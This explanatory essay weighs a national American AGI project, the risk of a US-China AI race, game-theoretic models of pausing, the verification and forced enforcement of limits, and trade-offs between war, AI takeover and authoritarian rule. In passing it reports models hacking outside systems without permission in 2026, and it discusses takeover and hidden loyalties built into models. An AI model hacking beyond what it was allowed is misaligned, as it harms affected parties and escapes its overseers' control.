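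In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have a government AGI project of some kind by 2027 or 2028. He expects the government to lead a joint venture with AI laboratories and cloud companies, perhaps through defence contracts, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and use a trillion-dollar computing cluster. Companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

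A government can also leave companies separate and direct them through contracts, orders and rules. The "Manhattan Project-like program" that Katzke and Futerman criticize was mostly of this kind, despite its name. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and recommended that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX Rating". Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders first, and the Pentagon reserves the rating for its most urgent programmes, such as nuclear missile submarines.

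When Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the programme, about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. He had told his colleagues to assume that they might be surprised at any time, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. A government that followed this advice would race whether or not China did, as American policymakers raced when they feared a missile gap.

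### How centralizing could make war more likely

A guarded state project with the same priority rating as nuclear submarines would look much more like a weapons programme than a chatbot company does, since the company has an obvious commercial reason to build better AI. Aschenbrenner calls his own proposed project "integrally a defense project". Its military character would strengthen Katzke and Futerman's argument that a rival might attack before the project succeeded. State control would matter less if Chinese leaders already assumed that American AI companies worked for the state.

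A national project also ties progress to national prestige. Kuiken named the Apollo programme as one of his models. In September 1963 President Kennedy proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the moon together, and within months Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with a communist country without its approval. The space race stayed peaceful, so prestige may do more to prevent cooperation than to start wars. But a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would find it hard to tell voters it was slowing down.

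A single project may be a more tempting target. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of stopping any one project. If America has three projects and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping all three is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. In the earlier example of a declining state, attacking made sense only if the chance of success was at least about 19 percent, so the state would attack if there were one project but not if there were three. Real projects are less independent because they rely on the same chip factories.

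A single organisation can spread its work across several sites. The Manhattan Project had major sites in Tennessee, Washington state and New Mexico, but each did work that the others couldn't, so losing any one of them would have crippled the project. The Allies exploited a similar weakness in Germany's nuclear research, which depended on heavy water from a single plant at Vemork in Norway. Norwegian commandos sabotaged the plant in February 1943, American bombers hit it that November, and saboteurs later sank the ferry carrying much of the remaining stock. These attacks show how much effort a government will put into attacking an enemy's bottleneck, but they don't show that a country would do so in peacetime, since the Allies were already at war with Germany.

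State control could make accidents more dangerous too. In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked outside systems without permission. If a private company's AI broke into a Chinese military network, Washington could say it hadn't ordered the attack and offer to punish the company. Beijing would be less likely to believe such a denial if the AI belonged to the Pentagon.

### How it could make war less likely

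The most common argument for a national project is that it would protect against theft. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Aschenbrenner thinks only the government could provide the strict vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection needed to keep them out. If he is right, a national project would preserve America's lead, reduce the pressure to race, and keep superintelligence away from other hostile states and terrorists. But Katzke and Futerman argue that China would have more reason to attack if it could no longer steal the technology. *America's Superintelligence Project* also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

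A single authority could also slow development down. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests are ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen the current model. Competing companies would have to agree on a delay, whereas one chain of command could order it. Regulation could do the same if AI developed gradually, but he doubts that regulators could keep up if the situation changed every week. He is confident that a government project would be better than leaving the decision to start-ups, but not that it would be competent.

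If the US government ran the only American AI project, it could promise China that it would limit AI development without first having to make several companies comply. This is convenient but not essential, because governments already make treaties that bind private industry. Inspectors enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, visit commercial chemical plants.

### What the Manhattan Project shows

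Aschenbrenner admires the speed of the Manhattan Project once it got going, but he doesn't want to copy its secrecy. Neither Congress as a whole nor the vice president knew about it. He suggests having the Senate confirm the officials who run an AI project.

The secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, which suggested that their scientists were working on a bomb. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets details of the design. Harry Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. When he mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin that July, Stalin already knew about it.

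Katzke and Futerman doubt that an AI project could stay secret, and the clue that Flyorov noticed is another reason for doubt. If leading AI researchers all stopped publishing, as the physicists did, and moved to a secure site, China would notice.

The Soviet Union responded by racing to build its own bomb. Stalin had started a small nuclear programme during the war, and two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima he ordered a much larger one under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria. The CIA thought the Soviets would probably have a bomb in mid-1953. They tested one, closely based on the American design, in August 1949, so America's monopoly lasted about half as long as the CIA expected.

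The Soviets never attacked the Manhattan Project, but this is weak evidence that China would leave an AI project alone. When the Manhattan Project was secret, the Soviet Union was America's ally, was fighting for survival against Germany, and had no practical way to strike its facilities. China has missiles that can reach any data centre in the United States.

The Manhattan Project is also evidence against the hope that a single authority would know when to slow down. The United States started the project because it feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet the project went on as fast as before. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the original reason no longer applied. The government had full power to stop the work, but by then it had other uses for the bomb.

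### An international project

Several governments could also build AGI together. Aschenbrenner wants a closer alliance of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Under that agreement, Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. The alliance would bring in more talent and resources, and its members could check one another's power.

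Britain's experience with nuclear cooperation shows the risk to junior partners. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Most members of Congress didn't know that the two countries had a secret agreement to share them. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An AI alliance would be safer for its smaller members if its terms were public and legally binding.

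In 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI, published *The International AGI Project Series*. The series examines how desirable a joint project between governments would be and what its best version might look like. One paper in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty and tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable.

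A joint project's effect on the risk of war depends most on whether it includes China. A project that combined the resources of many democracies but excluded China could look even more threatening to Beijing than an American one. Including China would remove much of the fear of exclusion, but members would have to share technology that supporters of a Western lead want to keep from Beijing.

A similar attempt with nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority. America would have kept its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. America already had the bomb by then, and Stalin was trying to catch up. This suggests that a joint AI project would be easier to agree on before either side had a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner proposes the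 reverse, which is to offer China terms once it is clearly losing.

### Should there be a single Western project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the most careful comparison between one project and several.

| Issue | How one project could help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western companies | It would have no Western competitors | Regulation could also reduce racing, and companies sometimes compete to be safer |
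| Racing with China | Combining all Western compute could widen the lead and leave time to slow down | China might centralize too, bureaucracy could slow America, and pausing might become politically harder |
| Theft | There would be fewer security systems to protect, with more resources for each | China would try harder and sooner to break in, and a very large project could have more weak points |
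| Power at home | Well-designed rules could limit the project's authority | No competitor could expose abuses, and officials could later ignore the rules |

Forethought considers it very unclear whether centralizing AI development would be good or bad. Its best guess is bad, because the concentration of power would outweigh modest benefits elsewhere. It puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. People who think the chance is much higher might favor centralizing, because each additional project is another chance for somebody to lose control. If three projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 27 percent.

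Forethought's final comparison covers AI takeover, who develops AGI first, the spread of dangerous technology, and concentrated power, but not war. Forethought mentions that China might blockade Taiwan in response to a merged project, and counts this only as something that could slow American AI. A blockade could also start a great-power war, so the case against centralizing is probably stronger than Forethought's analysis suggests.

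Forethought denies that a single project is inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, for example, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Forethought also describes options that fall between one project and several. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then give many companies models slightly behind the best. Or companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

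### Power at home

Forethought worries most that a single project could help a small group take permanent control of the United States. The project would have no domestic rival with comparable AI, and it would work closely with the president. Hidden loyalties would also be easier to build into its models, because fewer outside experts could discover them.

Aschenbrenner considers private companies the greater danger, since a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He points out that America relies on courts, elections and officers who would refuse illegal orders to control its government's nuclear weapons, rather than giving rival arsenals to private companies. This is a strong argument against unregulated companies, but the obedient robot soldiers he expects could not be relied on to refuse illegal orders.

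Weaker checks at home could also make war more likely. A president who could act without Congress, generals or independent companies would find it easier to start a war, and Beijing would have less reason to believe a promise of restraint.

### How far American state direction had gone by late 2026

Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations of AI, such as models hacking critical systems by themselves, to push Washington towards a government project. Models did begin hacking outside systems in 2026, but the government's main response was to ask companies to regulate themselves.

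On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Dario Amodei signed it and said it was only "a start". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them.

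The government has become more involved in other ways. In June Trump said the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). In July federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up research in 278 projects (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Trump's order creating the mission had compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission aims to apply AI to science, not to be first to AGI.

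In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and keep America in the lead. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force's members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. Putting the country's intelligence chief in charge gives Beijing some reason to see American AI as a security programme, even though companies still own the models and compete with each other.

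The government's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure it can put on a company it doesn't own. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026).

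In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) explains that the appeals court majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's influence over its own models is a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a similar designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

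The dispute supports Forethought's worry about concentrated power. Because Anthropic is a private company, it could refuse the government's terms in public and challenge the designation in court. The staff of a state-run project would find it much harder to do either. But the Pentagon can turn to Anthropic's competitors, so one company's refusal is a weak check unless others also refuse. Chinese officials could also take the dispute as a sign that the Pentagon wants AI for weapons without limits set by the developers, whether the laboratories are private or state-run.

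## Is China racing, and could both sides agree to limits?

Beijing's response to an American AI project would depend partly on what it wants from AI. China competes with the United States in AI, as it does in cars and solar panels. But the case for keeping a Western lead usually requires the stronger claim that China is trying to build AGI or superintelligence first and would use it to dominate other countries. Evidence of ordinary competition does little to support this claim.

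### What Beijing has planned

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its most important recent plan, the AI+ initiative of August 2025, is mostly about using AI. It calls for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, in fields from factories to public services. The plan has no date for AGI. If China's leaders expected superintelligence to be decisive within three years, they would probably not measure success by adoption in 2030.

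Some official language, however, could suggest that China is racing. In April 2023 the Politburo, a body of the Communist Party's top leaders, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the Beijing city government published measures to promote it the following month. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. Whether analysts see a race or an industrial policy therefore depends on how they translate it.

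The best evidence of Beijing's priorities may be that it kept out most of Nvidia's H200 chips. A government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would have taken them. Beijing accepted slower progress now for a stronger chip industry later, which makes sense if it expects the competition to last many years. But officials may instead have overrated Huawei's chips or feared hidden weaknesses in American ones.

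### What Chinese companies and the army are doing

Company leaders are more openly ambitious. Liang Wenfeng has said AGI is DeepSeek's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, presented a roadmap to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited the roadmap when it argued that a one-sided American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

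Alibaba planned to spread its investment over three years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital investments in 2025 alone, much of it on data centres. The difference could mean that Chinese companies are less ambitious, or only that they can't buy enough chips.

Wu's roadmap is also a company's plan, and it is no more proof of Beijing's intentions than Sam Altman's ambitions for OpenAI are proof of Washington's. But the Communist Party can direct Chinese companies more easily than Washington can direct American ones, and if it decided to race, some of those companies would already want to.

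Chinese models are close behind American ones, but that is evidence of ability more than of intent, because a country can stay that close by trying to get ahead or by copying the leader cheaply. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, cites figures from Stanford's AI Index. In a ranking based on head-to-head comparisons, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, which means it would win about 55 percent of comparisons between the two.

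China's army wants AI. The government's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentized" forms, and in 2025 the state arms maker Norinco showed a self-driving military vehicle that ran on a DeepSeek model. The United States has good reason to worry about such weapons, especially near Taiwan. But driving a vehicle or planning an attack doesn't require superintelligence, and American forces use AI for similar purposes.

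China has made many commitments on AI safety, but they are weak. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, in which 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments, and a government framework published in September 2025 listed loss of human control among the risks. Nobody outside China can check whether the companies keep their word, and few of them publish safety tests. Still, the statements show that Chinese officials can discuss AI takeover openly, which would help in a negotiation.

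### Did Americans invent the race?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who writes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and his co-authors agree that China doesn't talk or behave in public as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They also see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

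They also distrust the story because much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the government does and gain from policies that favour competition. Groups in that position have exaggerated foreign threats before. Some people who tell the story probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating the threat deliberately.

The danger is that believing China is racing could cause China to race. Suppose American officials relax safety rules and tighten chip controls because of this belief. Chinese leaders then see a rival that says it intends to dominate and is trying to hold them back, so they start a national programme to catch up. American officials cite the programme as proof that they were right. The two countries are now racing, although each government responded sensibly to what it saw.

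There are several replies to Ó hÉigeartaigh. Wu's roadmap and Liang's stated goal originated in China, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. China is also secretive, and a military programme might leave few public traces, so the absence of evidence counts for less than it would in a more open country. Finally, the claim that China is racing could be true even if it serves the interests of the people making it.

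Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also leaves open what China would do if the United States slowed down. A government that isn't racing today could start if it saw a chance to win. Aschenbrenner worries about this possibility because he expects Beijing to act once it understands what superintelligence could do.

The public evidence suggests that China wants to be a leading AI power and values wide use of AI more than being first to superintelligence, although some Chinese companies would like to build it. Confidence in this judgment is moderate for 2026 and low for 2028. It would therefore be risky for American policy to depend on China already racing, or on its never doing so.

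### When each side would hold back

Whether China would accept limits depends on its incentives as well as its intentions. In Roussel and colleagues' model, growing fear of a disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races whatever the other does, into a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to.

Each state in the model either races or pauses. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of superintelligence and causes a disaster for everyone. If a state that paused wins, there is no such chance. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster costs both states *C*. *W* is therefore the size of the winner's advantage, and *W* = 1 means that the loser gets nothing. State *i*'s expected score is

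P(*i* wins) × [*sᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*sⱼ*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *sⱼ*)*C*]

Here *s* is the chance that a state's own project turns out safe (0.85 if the state races and 1 if it pauses), and *j* is the rival.

Racing makes a state more likely to win. If two equal states make the same choice, each has an even chance. Roussel and colleagues use σ for the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is 0.1, a state that races alone has about an 82 percent chance of winning. The table gives a state's score with σ = 0.1 and *W* = 1, with all scores multiplied by 100.

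| What the two states do | Disaster is as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 1) | Disaster is four times as bad (*C* = 4) | Disaster is ten times as bad (*C* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 57 | 20 | −53 |
| Both race | 28 | −18 | −108 |
| It alone holds back | 6 | −31 | −104 |

When *C* = 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. A state scores 57 instead of 50 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 28 instead of 6 by racing against one that races. When *C* = 4, they are in a trust dilemma. Racing alone scores only 20, so a state would rather hold back if its rival does. It would still race against a racing rival, because −18 is better than −31. It will hold back only if it believes its rival is at least about 31 percent likely to do the same. When *C* = 10, a state holds back whatever its rival does.

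These games require different kinds of agreement. In the trust dilemma, a state will comply if it has reliable evidence that its rival is complying. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would cheat even on an honest rival, so it must also expect a penalty for cheating. The penalty can simply be that the rival starts racing again. If the rival caught the cheating early enough to catch up, the cheater would score 28 instead of 57. With *C* = 1, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught that early is above about 24 percent.

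### How a lead changes the bargain

The model also has an awkward result for people who want to negotiate from strength. If its rival holds back, a state prefers to hold back too when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

where *s* is 0.85 and *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For equal states and the same values of *W* and σ, the threshold is about 1.6. Now suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning. Its rival won't hold back until *C* reaches about 3.6, since holding back would mean almost certain defeat. The leader will hold back even against a racing rival once *C* is above about 1.4. Between those values the leader pauses and the rival races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

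A large lead makes it easier for the leader to be careful but harder to persuade the other side to join, which is why Beijing might refuse a global freeze. Sharing the benefits would help persuade the weaker state. If losing safely were worth 60 percent as much as winning, that state's threshold would fall from 3.6 to about 0.8. But the model leaves out threats, and supporters of a lead could argue that export controls would push China to accept terms it disliked.

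### What the models assume

Several assumptions in Roussel and colleagues' model favour restraint. The 15 percent risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. Roussel and colleagues also assume that pausing removes the risk completely and that both states still build superintelligence in the end, but slowly. If a pause left some danger, states would have to fear a disaster more before they would choose to pause. The model also has only two states, which each choose once.

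It doesn't include war. Counting a risk of preventive attack would make racing less attractive, as Katzke and Futerman argue.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly Western, including American opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. This evidence shows little about how Xi Jinping sees the danger, which matters because the model requires both governments to be afraid. Two of the seven co-authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check their mathematics.

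RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is less hopeful partly because, unlike Roussel and colleagues, it counts the returns countries earn on AI investment before anyone reaches AGI. In RAND's model, a country that stops therefore gives up money and power straight away. The results also depend on when leaders expect AGI and how much harm they think it could cause.

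An agreement to ban all AI progress would take these early returns away from both countries. They would give up much less under a limit on superintelligence that left them free to sell and use today's systems, and such a limit would fit the emphasis on adoption in China's AI+ plan.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, whom Anthropic later hired, helped lead the American side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and did not meet again while Biden was president.

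The most specific commitment came that November in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control matters because a false alarm from an automated system could start a nuclear war within minutes. But their one-sentence agreement isn't legally binding, and neither country can inspect the other's command system. It was also an easy promise to make, since neither government wanted to give that decision to a machine.

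In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would also serve American security by giving Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Beijing can learn about America in the same way, which may be why both sides agreed.

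A reported near miss made the talks look more urgent. Huxiu retells a CNN report that in the spring of 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst saw that the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN. If the account is right, an error by an AI far short of superintelligence nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

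CNN published the story on 18 September. Two days later American and Chinese negotiators met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington, and on 26 September the governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government has linked the channel to the ship. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

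At the time, the channel was little more than an idea. Huxiu pointed out that the two sides hadn't settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and that China feared Washington alone would write the definition. The negotiators made agreement easier by keeping chip controls off the agenda.

The November meetings added little that is certain. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control and Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.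 relations* (Xiong, 2026). That account, from China's state news agency, mentions no new AI agreement and no session of the dialogue, which both governments had promised to hold by the end of November.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese leaders agreed on basic safety rules. Relying on this report would be unwise without confirmation from either government. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described almost the opposite, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

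Washington's new limits on renting chips abroad took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and the two men still met warmly. So chip controls have not had the effect some critics feared, which was to stop the governments from talking about AI. It is unclear whether the controls would block a serious agreement, because the two countries haven't yet tried to negotiate one.

### What a hotline can do

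A channel for the United States and China to discuss AI incidents could prevent some wars without slowing AI development. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Washington could admit it within hours, before Beijing decided that China was under attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for making such conversations routine before an emergency.

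China's record gives some reason to doubt that a communication channel between the two governments would help, because China might not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

A hotline also doesn't necessarily lead to limits on weapons. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't sign their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles until 1972. In those nine years, the Soviet nuclear stockpile roughly tripled. If AI is advancing as fast as Amodei thinks, a similar delay in limiting AI would be far too long.

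### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could verify limits on the physical equipment for AI much more easily than limits on ideas or software.

| What an agreement might limit | How inspectors could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Very large data centres | Satellite images, power records and visits | Whether a known site is doing banned work |
| Advanced chips | Counting chips as they leave the few factories that make them | Smuggled chips and undeclared older stocks |
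| Large training runs | Monitoring the chips and the connections between them | Runs at secret sites |
| Release of dangerous models | Repeating the developer's safety tests | Models that the developer keeps for itself |
| Research into better methods | Interviews and whistleblowers | Most of it |
| Military use | Very little | Nearly all of it |

The number of violations inspectors would miss depends partly on how low the limit is. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it at a monitored site. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit, so owners below the threshold pose little danger.

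A secret site with 1,000 such chips would need only 29 days. It would use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes, which is easy to hide in an industrial district. The largest AI data centres use hundreds of times more and are hard to hide from satellites. Inspectors could therefore be fairly confident of catching a project on the scale of today's leading models, but much less confident of catching one just above MIRI's limit.

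Progress in research would make verification harder every year. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two thirds each year, a developer would need less than half a percent of the original amount after five years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that developers will probably be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. MIRI would restrict some research for this reason, but governments would find research much harder to police than data centres. Verification could not keep an agreement reliable indefinitely, but it could do so for some years, perhaps long enough for alignment research to make progress.

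Both governments would also have to let foreign inspectors into places that hold commercial and military secrets. China has resisted discussing its nuclear weapons in detail, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. Inspections would be difficult for the United States too, because its most advanced data centres serve the Pentagon as well as ordinary customers. Amodei's plan allows agreements with authoritarian states only if they can be verified, so its third step could depend on solving these problems.

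An agreement between the United States and China also wouldn't bind other countries. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Most were small, and the two governments together could deny chips to nearly all of them, but someone would still have to decide what to do about a country that refused to stop.

### Enforcing a ban by force

Supporters of an agreement, like supporters of a Western lead, have to consider whether their policy could cause a war. In a March 2023 article for Time, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not signed the ban, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop such runs. MIRI's draft agreement is more cautious and begins with inspections and diplomacy, but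 it also allows force as a last resort.

Bombing data centres to enforce limits could start the war that longtermists fear. A strike on a data centre in China would be an attack on a nuclear power, as would a Chinese strike on an American project. The attacker would also be acting on uncertain evidence. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it was wrongly convinced that Saddam Hussein had hidden chemical and biological weapons, although inspectors had found none. If intelligence agencies had a 2 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that a nuclear power was cheating, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 years would be about 33 percent.

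Yudkowsky replied to his critics that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first, and that states enforce every serious law and treaty with some threat of force. A country could avoid an attack by obeying a rule known in advance. His position rests on his belief that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If that is true, even a high risk of war is better than letting a project finish, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Someone who thinks the chance of AI takeover is 5 or 10 percent has much less reason to agree.

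His reply also works better if the violator is a small country than if it is China. If the United States and China both supported the ban, they could probably stop a smaller country by cutting off its chips, and even an air raid on it would be unlikely to start a war between the two powers. If China broke the ban, enforcing it would mean a great-power war. Chinese leaders would be most likely to break it if they didn't believe that superintelligence was deadly, and they would then see a strike on their data centres as plain aggression.

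People who think a race is dangerous but survivable could rely on a milder penalty, in which each side threatens to resume development if the other cheats. Yudkowsky can't, because the threat isn't credible from a state that shares his fears. In the last column of the payoff table, where a disaster is ten times as bad as a win is good, a state does better by holding back even while its rival races. A government that fears superintelligence that much needs another way to stop its rival from cheating.

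## How to weigh war against AI takeover and authoritarian rule

Yudkowsky would accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent an AI takeover. Aschenbrenner wants a large American lead even though he thinks the AI race could end during a world war. They disagree partly about facts, such as how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, and partly about how bad each disaster would be. A simple sum helps separate the two disagreements.

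### A simple comparison

For each danger, multiply the change in probability that a policy causes by the share of the future's value that the danger would destroy. Then add the results:

expected loss = Σ Δ*p* × *L*

Δ*p* is the change in probability, which is negative if the policy makes the danger less likely. *L* is the share of value lost, from 0 for no loss to 1 for extinction. A policy does more good than harm if the total is below zero.

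The numbers in this table are invented. They compare racing with the best alternative that is really open.

| Danger | Change in probability | Share of value lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting authoritarian rule | −5 points | 0.5 | −0.025 |
| Great-power war | +2 points | 0.1 | +0.002 |
| AI takeover | +1 point | 1 | +0.010 |
| Total | | | −0.013 |

Racing prevents 0.025 of harm by making authoritarian rule less likely and adds 0.012 through war and takeover, so it does more good than harm. But if it raises the chance of takeover by 3 percentage points instead of 1, it adds 0.032 and does more harm than good. The two sides are equal at an increase of 2.3 points. Nobody can measure a policy's effect on AI takeover that precisely, so two careful people could easily reach opposite conclusions.

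War has less influence on the result. If racing left the chance of takeover unchanged, it would have to raise the chance of war by 25 percentage points to cancel the gain. If a war destroyed half of the future's value instead of a tenth, 5 points would be enough.

In this sum, a 1 percent chance of losing everything is no worse than a certain loss of 1 percent. Some people think the 1 percent chance is worse. If they gave takeover twice the weight, racing would have an expected loss of 0.022 and would still be slightly better.

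### One danger can lead to another

War can lead to both AI takeover and authoritarian rule. 80,000 Hours points out that an authoritarian state that won a great-power war might use its influence and digital surveillance to entrench its power worldwide. War could also end the cooperation that keeps someone from releasing a dangerous AI system by mistake.

These indirect effects could account for most of the one-tenth loss listed for war in the table. Suppose a war directly destroys 2 percent of the future's value. Suppose it also has a 10 percent chance of causing lasting authoritarian rule, which would destroy half of that value, and a 3 percent chance of causing an AI takeover, which would destroy all of it. The total expected loss is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.1. Anyone who includes these effects in the loss from war has to leave them out of the other two rows to avoid counting them twice.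 For the expected loss from war to reach half of the future's value, war would have to be much more likely to cause the other two outcomes. A 60 percent chance of lasting authoritarian rule and an 18 percent chance of takeover would be enough.

Some effects of war might be good in the long run. Before World War II most of the world was autocratic, and a wave of democratisation followed the Allied victory. A war over Taiwan might destroy its chip factories, which would slow AI and give safety researchers more time. These possibilities are no reason to want a war, but they make its long-term harm hard to estimate.

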